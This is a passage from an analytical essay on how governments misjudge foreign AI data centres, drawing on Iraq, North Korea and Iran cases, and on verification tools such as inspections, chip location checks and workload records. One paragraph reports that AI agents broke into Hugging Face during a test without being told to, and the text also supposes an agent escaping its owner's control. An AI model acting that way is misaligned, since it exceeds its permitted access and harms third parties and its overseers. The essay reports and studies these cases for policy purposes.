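A crisis can also remove the main restraint on striking a powerful rival, which is fear of retaliation. In the third row of the table, the threshold was 31 percent because retaliation made *K* so large. If a government thinks war is coming anyway, over Taiwan for example, it will expect to suffer most of that damage whether or not it bombs a data center. It then leaves that damage out of *K*, and the threshold can fall back toward 2.5 percent. The same evidence that was far too weak in peacetime may then seem sufficient.

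A wrongful strike can also escalate through retaliation. The owner's government may disbelieve the attacker's explanation, as China did after Belgrade, and hit back to prevent more attacks. Iran and Ukraine presented their 2026 strikes on data centers as responses to earlier attacks. Nuclear powers could go further. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If a wrongful strike carried even a modest risk of such an outcome, *F* would be much larger than 20. With *F* at 300, *K* at 5 and *M* at 1,000, the threshold rises from 2.5 percent to 23 percent.

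### Blaming the wrong attacker

A government can also start a conflict by misjudging who damaged its own project, or whether anyone did. Training runs often fail. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. A government that expected sabotage could see a suspicious pattern in a record like that.

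Suppose that one failure in 400 is sabotage, and that investigators find a clue that is ten times as likely after sabotage as after an ordinary fault. The chance of sabotage is still only about 2 percent. But if governments announced that they would sabotage threatening AI projects, investigators would reasonably begin with higher odds, and some ordinary failures would look like attacks. Delaney notes that a rival could damage trust in a model merely by claiming to have planted malicious code in it.

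An agency can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss sabotage as an accident. Stuxnet, the computer code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, went undetected for a time partly because its effects looked like ordinary breakdowns. Fearon sees one benefit in this confusion. Commanders who can't tell an enemy's interference from faults in their own systems trust those systems less and may be slower to start a complicated operation. That might discourage a missile strike, but it would hardly restrain a government that wanted to retaliate with a cyberattack.

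AI agents add a harder case, in which the attack is real but nobody ordered it. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test without being told to. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese laboratory in the same way, Chinese investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to the company's servers but wrongly conclude that Washington was behind it. Washington's denial would be no more useful as evidence than Iraq's account of its aluminum tubes was.

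RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a similar problem, run four times with different players. Participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. They favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Retaliating against China, for example, could make it harder to get Chinese help in shutting down an AI that was attacking both countries. An exercise with volunteers can't show what a real cabinet would do, but the players faced a realistic choice in having to advise the president before they knew who the attacker was.

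## How adversaries can exploit ambiguity

Sometimes a government misjudges a site because someone has deliberately misled it. A weak state can hint at weapons it doesn't have, and a stronger one can hide its weapons. Either can build a decoy that draws an attack onto a harmless building. A third party that wants two governments to fight can give one of them false evidence about the other.

### Was Saddam bluffing?

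In *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its 2004 report, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had bluffed about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of them had kept American troops from marching on Baghdad in 1991. By the mid-1990s he had essentially none left, but he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. He also wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which required showing that the weapons were gone, and the group found that he never resolved this contradiction.

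Saddam said something similar to George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in 2004. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) contains the notes of 20 interviews and five conversations. According to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*, he told Piro that he had kept inspectors out mainly because of Iran, and that he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction. The Mail & Guardian adds that he expected inspectors to show the Iranians where they could do the most damage. These remarks are weaker evidence of bluffing than they first seem, because a ruler might want to keep details of his defenses from an enemy without pretending to have chemical weapons.

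Historians who have read the captured Iraqi records mostly reject the theory that Saddam bluffed about having weapons of mass destruction. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no trace of a strategy of "deterrence by doubt" in millions of pages. The Iraqi general who coined the phrase later withdrew it, saying that Western press reports had influenced him. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his own leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". The Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995) summarizes an earlier recording in which he also said that Iraq had no such weapons. Iraq publicly denied having them for a decade, which would be unusual for a state trying to bluff.

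The absence of a written strategy doesn't show whether Saddam planned to bluff, because the Iraq Survey Group's witnesses said he never discussed deception as a policy. But those witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution and had reason to say that he had fooled them too. Their accounts also conflict with the records about what his subordinates knew. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told interrogators that Saddam surprised his generals in December 2002 by admitting that Iraq had no such weapons, whereas Helfont finds that Saddam had consistently told his subordinates the truth. Saddam probably had no plan to bluff but saw some benefit in Iran's uncertainty, and so made less effort to end it.

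### The cheater's dilemma

The rival explanation is that Iraq wanted to prove its innocence but had made that almost impossible. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders could not decide how much to reveal, because revealing more made sanctions relief less likely, while continued denial kept the sanctions in place. In 1991 Iraq hid some weapons from inspectors, then secretly destroyed them without keeping records. To explain where they had gone, it would have had to admit that it had lied about them.

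Reid Pauly, a political scientist, traces this fear through the recordings in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion*. In 1991 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, told the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar to declare only what the inspectors already knew. By August Saddam was complaining that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread." Kamil's defection in 1995 forced Iraq to admit much more, but inspectors and American officials took the admissions as proof of dishonesty and demanded more. Pauly therefore blames both sides. After 1998 Washington made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam did, which left him little reason to cooperate. Pauly found no new evidence that Saddam was trying to deter Iran.

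Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to cooperate. *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, says they behaved as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. They had reason to be nervous. In July 1998 inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document about the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. The brigadier who had failed to hide it was sentenced by a court to at least five years in prison.

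Much of what looked like an Iraqi effort to hide weapons of mass destruction had other motives. The Survey Group learned that security officers took home papers about Saddam's family before inspections and brought them back afterward. The minister for military industry hid records of illegal purchases of conventional arms. The army moved equipment to farms and houses to protect it from cruise missiles, and Aziz said it never occurred to the officials in charge that this would look suspicious. In his speech to the UN, Colin Powell cited an intercepted order to clean a site before inspectors arrived. According to Helfont, Iraqi records show that officials feared residue from a long-dead program would cause a false alarm.

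A company that had trained an ordinary commercial model on smuggled chips would face a cheater's dilemma too. Opening its purchase records to prove that the model was harmless would expose it to prosecution or sanctions. It would therefore hide the records, as a secret military laboratory would, and foreign analysts could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was hiding a weapons program.

### When doubt deters and when it invites attack

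*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyzes who gains when a state keeps quiet about its weapons. In its model, a small power can pay to try to arm itself, though the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power decides whether to attack. There is a small chance that the small power is reckless enough to share its weapons with terrorists.

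In simplified form, the big power attacks if

*a* > *q*(*c* − *d*),

where *a* is its gain from attacking an unarmed rival, *q* is the chance that the rival is armed, *c* is the added cost of fighting an armed one, and *d* is the harm it expects if it leaves an armed one alone. Suppose that *c* − *d* is 60 and that the chance of the rival being armed is one in three. A big power that doesn't know whether the rival is armed will then attack if *a* is above 20.

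| Big power | *a* | If it knows the rival is unarmed | If it knows the rival is armed | If it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | −10 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| Mild opportunist | 10 | Attacks | Holds back | Holds back |
| Tough opportunist | 40 | Attacks | Holds back | Attacks |
| Hawk | 70 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

Doubt about whether a small power is armed protects an unarmed state from a big power that is a mild opportunist. The same doubt leads a tough opportunist to attack an armed state that it would have left alone had it seen the weapons. Ambiguity therefore benefits the small power if its likely enemies are mostly mild. An armed state might still not want to show its weapons, because the big power could conclude that only a reckless government would advertise them and attack for that reason.

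The big power can gain from not knowing whether the small power is armed. If inspections always revealed weakness, and weakness always invited attack, the small power would have a strong incentive to arm. Doubt deters some attacks even when it is unarmed, so it arms less often. Doves and hawks never lose from this, because they would make the same choice whatever inspectors found. Opportunists gain too if weapons are fairly expensive to develop. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and some opportunists would rather know. If weapons are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even if inspections revealed its weakness, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

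The argument transfers poorly to AI. Baliga and Sjöström left out any benefit of weapons that depends on others knowing about them, such as prestige, and in their model an ordinary small power wants weapons only for defense. Companies build data centers to make money and would build them whatever rival governments knew. Secrecy would therefore do little to reduce the world's AI compute, so ambiguity would lose its main benefit in the model, while mistaken attacks would still happen.

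### Did doubt help Iraq?

Strategists sometimes suggest that ambiguity favors the weaker side, because it takes few resources and makes a stronger enemy hesitate. Iraq's position was harder because it had two enemies who wanted opposite reassurances. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack if it were growing stronger. He finds that ambiguity can make sense, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

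Iran did not invade Iraq between 1991 and 2003, but it's hard to credit Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons for that. Iraqi commanders told the Iraq Survey Group that Iran's army was in poor condition and that they would have seen an invasion coming. The United States went from air strikes in the 1990s to invasion in 2003. Iraq's weapons had not changed much in those years, but the September 11 attacks had turned the United States from something like a mild opportunist into a tough one or a hawk.

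Saddam Hussein misjudged the United States. Tariq Aziz said Saddam thought the Americans would not risk a ground war. In December 2002 Saddam ordered full cooperation with inspectors, and in early 2003 his National Assembly banned weapons of mass destruction, but a few months were not enough to reverse a reputation for concealment built over twelve years. A weak state can choose to be vague about its weapons, but it may be unable to remove the doubt when it needs to.

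The doubt did not deter the United States, and how much it contributed to the invasion depends on why the United States went to war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (Stieb 2023) divides historians into a security school, which emphasizes fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that Washington wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. On Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro side with the security school, arguing that the main motive was to stop a suspected nuclear program. If they are right, convincing disclosure might have prevented the war. If the hegemony school is right, disclosure would mainly have removed the war's public justification.

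Iran's recent experience also counts against the claim. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that Iranian leaders probably saw an advantage in being close to a bomb from October 2023 until about April 2024, when they took visible steps toward weapons-grade uranium. In the end the program made Iran less secure. Israel has done much better by neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons, but it almost certainly has them, along with the strongest air force in its region. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that ambiguity works best for a state that would survive if the truth came out.

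A government that felt weak in AI could bluff by hinting at a secret model that can disable its enemies' power grids. Outsiders would find the claim hard to disprove, since satellite images don't reveal a model's abilities and a demonstration can be staged. But a rival that believed the hint would be more willing to strike, because it would think a dangerous project was both more likely to exist and more harmful. No government is publicly known to have tried this, though companies do exaggerate their progress, usually to impress investors and customers.

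### Hiding a real project

Adversaries can also hide their strength, as Iraq did well in the 1980s. Pauly describes how Saddam, after losing the Osirak reactor, told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. This closed off some routes to a bomb, including plutonium, but Israel did not learn of the secret enrichment work until 1989. Iraq also passed off Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, as an animal feed factory. According to the Survey Group, the UN suspected the truth but could not confirm it until Iraq confessed in 1995. Syria similarly used false walls to disguise its al-Kibar site.

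This strategy is best documented in AI competition, where the usual motive is to evade export controls. Besides the alleged "phantom data centers" that supplied DeepSeek, there are two schemes that American prosecutors have described in detail. In December 2025 they said that smugglers had relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name, Sandkyan, before shipping them to China. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors after the real ones had gone. These are accusations, but they show that an inspector learns little by counting servers.

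Hiding a military project among ordinary data centers also puts the other sites at risk. Suppose a government learns that a rival has moved such a project into one of 50 data centers. Each has a 2 percent chance of being the right one. If the government destroyed 25 of them, it would have an even chance of stopping the project, and it would have destroyed at least 24 uninvolved sites.

A state can also mix military with civilian work so that any attack harms civilians. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq held hundreds of Westerners hostage and placed many of them at power stations, factories and military sites to discourage bombing. It released them that December. The laws of war forbid using civilians as shields and require governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. An army that rents computers from a commercial cloud gets much the same protection, usually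 without intending to, since renting is cheaper than building. An attacker therefore can't infer from the mixture that the facility's owner is using its customers as shields.

### Decoys that draw a strike

Armies have long built fake targets. During the Second World War, Britain lit controlled fires in open country at night to look like burning cities, and by one estimate these "Starfish" sites drew nearly 1,000 tons of German bombs. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of Ukraine's American-made rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The copies also inflated Russia's count of destroyed launchers. An American diplomat said Russia had claimed to destroy more launchers than the United States had sent.

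A fake AI data center would need cooling units, generators and a substation, none of which would have to work well. It would also need heat to fool a thermal camera. Ten megawatts of electric heaters, enough to imitate roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would use about $7 million of electricity a year at $80 a megawatt-hour. The chips themselves would cost about $300 million at $30,000 each. The owner could also post guards or advertise jobs for engineers with security clearances, to suggest that the site hides something secret.

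In a war, a decoy data center would serve to waste an enemy's missiles and protect the real site. In peacetime, its owner might hope to discredit the attacker for bombing an empty hall or, worse, a working hospital archive disguised as a military site. This would be reckless, because the owner would be inviting an attack on its own territory that might not stop at one building. No one has publicly documented a decoy data center built to attract a strike. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, if the charges are true, were meant to reassure inspectors.

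### False evidence from third parties

False evidence can come from someone other than the government under suspicion. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt announced that he had a secret German map showing how Hitler would divide up South America. The map came from British intelligence, which wanted the United States in the war and had probably forged it. Roosevelt seems to have believed it was real. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war six weeks later, so the map probably made little difference.

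Exiles also have an incentive to supply false information. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2006 that Ahmad Chalabi's Iraqi National Congress had tried to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors. Chalabi told a British newspaper in 2004 that he and his colleagues were "heroes in error", and that what they had said before the war no longer mattered because Saddam was gone. The WMD Commission judged that sources connected with the group had little effect on the prewar estimates, which depended much more on Curveball. An Iraqi recording from 1995 contains a similar complaint from Saddam's side, that a "traitor" had falsely told the UN that Iraq still had missiles.

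Forgery is now much easier. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, several Indian news outlets reported a fabricated video in which a Pakistani general admitted losing two fighter jets, according to the investigative group Bellingcat. That summer, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and contacted three foreign ministers, The Washington Post reported. In March 2026, the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, published a satellite picture purporting to show a wrecked American radar in the Gulf. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter an older photograph of a base in Bahrain. The parked cars were in exactly the same places in both images.

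None of these fakes is known to have caused an attack, and an agency with its own satellites would not have relied on the Iranian picture. Forged text is a greater danger for judgments about AI facilities. The documents that could best reveal a data center's workload, such as rental contracts, invoices and lists of running jobs, are among the easiest to invent. Analysts checked the al-Kibar photographs against overhead images, but they can't check a contract that way. A forger using a language model would also avoid most of the clumsy errors that exposed the Niger forgeries.

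The possibility of forgery also weakens genuine documents as evidence. Suppose that 1 in 100 comparable sites is a covert project, and that an agency would obtain an incriminating contract for half of the covert projects but only 1 in 1,000 innocent sites. A contract then raises the chance that a site is covert from 1 percent to about 83 percent. If forgers planted such contracts at 5 percent of innocent sites, the same document would raise it only to about 9 percent. An agency can limit the damage by tracing how it got a document and asking who else could have supplied it.

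There is no public evidence that anyone has forged documents about an AI facility to provoke an attack. Many actors would have a motive, including a company that wanted a foreign competitor sanctioned, an exile group that wanted its home government overthrown, or a smaller state that wanted two AI powers to weaken each other.

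## Inspection, disclosure and reversible measures

Photographs, informants and documents can all mislead a government about a foreign site, and the most direct remedy is to look inside. Governments have sometimes done so before using force. Those inspections show which questions access can settle, and Iran's recent history shows how an attack affects later access.

### A ship without its cargo

In late July 1993 American agencies received intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. "We thought this was solid gold intelligence," an American official recalled in an oral history excerpted by van Heijst (2018). President Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, had lost patience with China and insisted on acting on the report.

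The United States publicly accused a Chinese ship of carrying the chemicals thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which China angrily denied. American planes and warships tracked the ship around the Persian Gulf while diplomats spent days persuading governments there to let it dock. Saudi officials then led a search of its 600 containers at Dammam. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, the State Department admitted that the search had found no sign of the chemicals.

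The search could settle the matter because the accusation concerned two named substances in a limited number of containers. The mistake embarrassed Washington and angered Beijing, and the ship's owner lost several weeks, but nobody died and the *Yinhe* continued its voyage.

### Empty tunnels in North Korea

In 1998 American officials suspected North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, which would have broken a 1994 agreement with the United States. The evidence was circumstantial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* describes South Korean reports of a heavy military guard, high-voltage wire around an artificial lake and a cavern big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. One South Korean lawmaker claimed the plant would eventually supply eight to ten weapons a year.

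North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and demanded $300 million to let Americans in. It settled for food aid, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the value of what North Korea received after the visit at about $300 million. In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site, measuring and filming every underground area. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999).

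The tunnels were empty, but a real reactor site might have looked just as bare at that stage. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes the State Department's spokesman as saying that construction had not reached the point at which equipment would be expected. The tunnels' dimensions were stronger evidence. American experts concluded that they were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly designed for reprocessing, but that North Korea could adapt the site with substantial modifications. A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

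The visits therefore corrected a false belief about what was at Kumchang-ri but didn't establish what North Korea had meant to put there. They also rewarded North Korea for looking suspicious. The first visit came about five months after talks began, which did little harm to the evidence because a government can't easily reshape a mountain. The owner of a data center could remove every chip in that time and change the workload in minutes.

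### Why Washington discounted the inspections in Iraq

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, weeks after American agencies had issued their mistaken estimate, and left on March 18, 2003, the day before the war began. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives their record:

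| | IAEA | Blix's commission |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 237 | 731 |
| Sites visited | 148 | 411 |
| Sites nobody had inspected before | 27 | 88 |
| Main result | No evidence of a nuclear weapons program | Illegal missiles and a few old chemical items, but no mobile weapons plants |

The commission supervised the destruction of 72 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the UN's range limit. It also found 231 missile engines that Iraq had imported illegally and 14 empty warheads suitable for chemical weapons. The inspectors could evidently find things Iraq had not declared. But they had interviewed only 14 of the 54 scientists they had asked to see in private, and Blix doubted that anyone could speak freely under Saddam Hussein.

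The Bush administration had dismissed inspections before they resumed. In August 2002 Vice President Cheney warned that they might provide "false comfort", and officials noted that inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush argued that Iraq had to show where its weapons were, and that inspectors were not there to search a country the size of California. American officials also inferred from clean sites that Iraq had cleaned them. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Blix told the Security Council on February 14 that this evidence could have another explanation.

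Some of this skepticism was reasonable. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and its new declarations left the same weapons unaccounted for. In his final briefing, reported in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix conceded that weapons might still exist but warned against assuming so just because Iraq had not accounted for them.

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring when the searchers would probably have found something if the accusation were true. Suppose officials were 80 percent sure that Iraq had chemical shells, and that inspectors would miss well-hidden shells half the time. Finding none should have lowered the officials' confidence only to 67 percent. A nuclear program is harder to hide because it needs large plants, rare equipment and many staff. If officials thought such a program 50 percent likely, and inspectors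 had only a 10 percent chance of missing it, finding nothing should have lowered their confidence to 9 percent. The inspections were therefore much stronger evidence against the nuclear claim than against the chemical one, and the administration went to war without making that distinction. On March 7 Blix had asked for more time, which he thought would be months rather than years.

### Iran before and after the strikes

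In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025), by FactCheck.org, reports that President Trump appeared to contradict her in June, though she insisted they were saying the same thing. Gandhi, in the Business Standard, notes that she had also called Iran's uranium stockpile unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

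Israel drew a more alarming conclusion. In *Operation Rising Lion*, his speech announcing Israel's June 13 attack, Netanyahu (2025) said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons. The two governments largely agreed about the uranium but differed over whether Iran had begun to build a bomb. Israel has not published enough of its evidence for outsiders to judge.

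On June 12 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to a visit, which the agency planned for the next day. Israel attacked on the morning of the planned visit, and the inspectors canceled it. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

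The attacks did great damage. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate that the campaign knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. But it also left the inspectors able to see much less:

| Period | What IAEA inspectors could check |
|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | Declared enrichment plants and the uranium stockpile, through hundreds of inspections a year |
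| July 2025 to February 2026 | 12 of the 13 declared sites that the bombing had not affected, each at least once, but none of the bombed ones |
| After new American and Israeli strikes began on February 28, 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant |

The most serious gap in inspections concerns Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026) states that the agency cannot provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the 440.9 kilograms survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

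Commercial satellite images have not made up for the lack of access. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at the bombed enrichment plants. The IAEA reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that without access it could not confirm the purpose of the activity at the plants.

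Iran restricted inspectors long before it was bombed. In February 2021 it stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) early design information about new plants, and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its obligations. The strikes made the existing uncertainty about Iran's nuclear program much worse. Within three weeks of the first attack, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It accepted a new inspection plan in September 2025 but abandoned it in November, on the day the board demanded fuller reports.

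The 2026 strikes ended most of the access inspectors had regained. The strikes began two days after a round of American-Iranian talks, with technical discussions due the following week. In March, Gabbard said in written testimony that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 bombing, Defense One (2026) reported. She did not read that sentence aloud and instead told senators that Iran was trying to recover from the damage. She also said only the president could decide whether a threat was imminent, according to Time (2026).

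*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump threatens its nuclear sites. Inspectors can't tell whether this is Iran's real reason or an excuse to hide its uranium. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy (2026) quotes four Western governments complaining that they have been unable to track the stockpile for a year and a half. One of the four, the United States, had bombed some of the sites.

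A defender of the strikes could answer that ruining the program was worth knowing less about it. That argument is fair for the centrifuges but weaker for the uranium, which was the part closest to a bomb.

### Why states refuse to be inspected

Iran also fears what inspectors might reveal. It complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to protect its confidential data. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this kind of fear is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to reassure a rival but not so much that it helps the rival win a war, and often no arrangement does both.

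In early 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had reason to keep Saddam's movements secret even though its weapons were gone. Its obstruction of the inspections was therefore consistent both with hiding weapons and with a reasonable fear that he would be assassinated.

For AI, an inspector could help an enemy to copy as well as to target. A trained model is a file. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and at two bytes each they occupy about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A visitor who learned how a laboratory trained its models might not even need the file. The owner should accept an inspection only if

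reduction in the chance of attack × loss from an attack > expected cost of what the inspectors learn.

If a visit would cut the chance of attack from 10 to 2 percent, and an attack would cost $30 billion, the visit is worth $2.4 billion to the owner. A cloud company with few secrets would probably agree to one, but a leading AI laboratory, whose work foreign governments most want to check, might not.

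Nuclear inspectors have sometimes avoided the trade-off between verification and secrecy by measuring one thing and leaving the rest covered. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find that AI has no comparable test for a model's dangers, because methods for examining its inner workings do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

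### What could do this for AI

Checking the chips and what they are computing is easier. Governments and companies already have partial versions of most of the measures below, but no international system joins them.

| Measure | Error it might catch | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Wrong function or owner | A short-lived American reporting rule |
| On-site visits | Wrong function or stage | Checks on buyers of export-controlled chips |
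| Chip location checks | Wrong country or owner | Optional software from Nvidia |
| Workload records | Wrong stage or tenant | Companies' private logs; international checks are only proposals |
| Hotlines | Wrong author of an attack | Military lines between some rivals |

A 2023 executive order required American companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The threshold was too high to cover a fleet of the size DeepSeek says it has, and the reports went to the US government rather than to any rival government.

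An international register would help mainly by shrinking the list of suspects. In an invented example, 2 of 200 large data centers are covert military projects. If owners declared 95 percent of the innocent sites and neither covert one, about 12 undeclared sites would remain, and each would have a 17 percent chance of being covert instead of 1 percent. The gain disappears if the military work is hidden inside a declared commercial site, so somebody has to check the declarations.

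On-site inspectors could count chips, examine the cabling and see whether a hall was finished. They would also have to test the machines, since smugglers allegedly fooled auditors with dummy servers. The workload would be harder to establish because the owner could change it before the visit.

The number of inspectors needed for large sites looks manageable. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that the IAEA previously spent more than 1,000 person-days a year on inspections in Iran, or about 45 for each of the country's 22 declared facilities. At the same rate, inspecting the world's 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts would take roughly 15,000 to 60,000 person-days a year, the work of 75 to 300 full-time inspectors. Searching for very small clusters looks harder. Parshall estimates that it would take 30,000 visits a year in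 the United States alone.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The check could expose chips smuggled from Southeast Asia to China, but a switched-off chip looks the same as a stolen one.

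Location checks on exported chips are the measure closest to use. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have required them within 180 days of becoming law, and Reuters reported that December that Nvidia had built location software for customers to install if they chose. But such checks can also create distrust. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track or disable them.

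**Workload records.** In a 2023 proposal, the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The owner would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments to see whether each produced the next snapshot. If an owner had faked 5 percent of the segments in a long record, repeating 60 would catch at least one fake about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Inspectors could do this in a sealed room that no data could leave.

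Such records could show that a hall was serving customers rather than training a large model, or that a run was at an early stage, but not what the owner meant to do with the result. They would also omit undeclared chips.

A government that finds foreign code in its data center could use a hotline to ask the suspected state about it before retaliating. A bare denial would prove little, but the other side could send server logs or help shut down an AI agent that had escaped its owner's control. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

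In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent methods. These include security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and interviews and whistleblower protection. But much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against determined cheating, and the millions of chips already in use lack built-in features designed for verification. Interviews and visits need no new hardware, so governments could start with those.

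### How much of a mistake can be undone

A government that can't get access still has options short of an attack, and some make it easier than others to correct an error.

| Action | What the government can do if it was wrong | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | Accept the answer | Some goodwill |
| Ask for a visit | Clear the site, as at Kumchang-ri | Any secrets the visitors learned |
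| Delay a shipment | Release it, as with the *Yinhe* | Time and money |
| Impose sanctions or export controls | Lift them | Customers and months of growth |
| Corrupt a training run | Admit it, so that the owner can restart from a saved copy | Computing time and trust in the owner's other models |
| Bomb the site | Apologize and pay | Lives, the building and much of the evidence |

Steps taken before a strike, such as inspection and disclosure, also produce information because the other side has to respond. A strike destroys most of the evidence. Syria cleared the ruins of al-Kibar before inspectors arrived, and no independent team tested al-Shifa's soil before the missiles landed. Covert sabotage is harder to reverse than it looks, since a government that wants to stay anonymous can't easily warn its victim that a model has been corrupted.

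A mistaken measure, even a reversible one, stays in place unless somebody reviews it. The Treasury froze the al-Shifa factory owner's money for about nine months and released it only when it had to defend the freeze in court. Officials have little to gain from admitting a mistake, so sanctions on a suspected AI company should lapse after a few months unless the government produces new evidence. Renewing them on the old evidence would repeat the error at Minab, where reviewers kept renewing a target record that was years out of date.

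### Does delay help the cheat?

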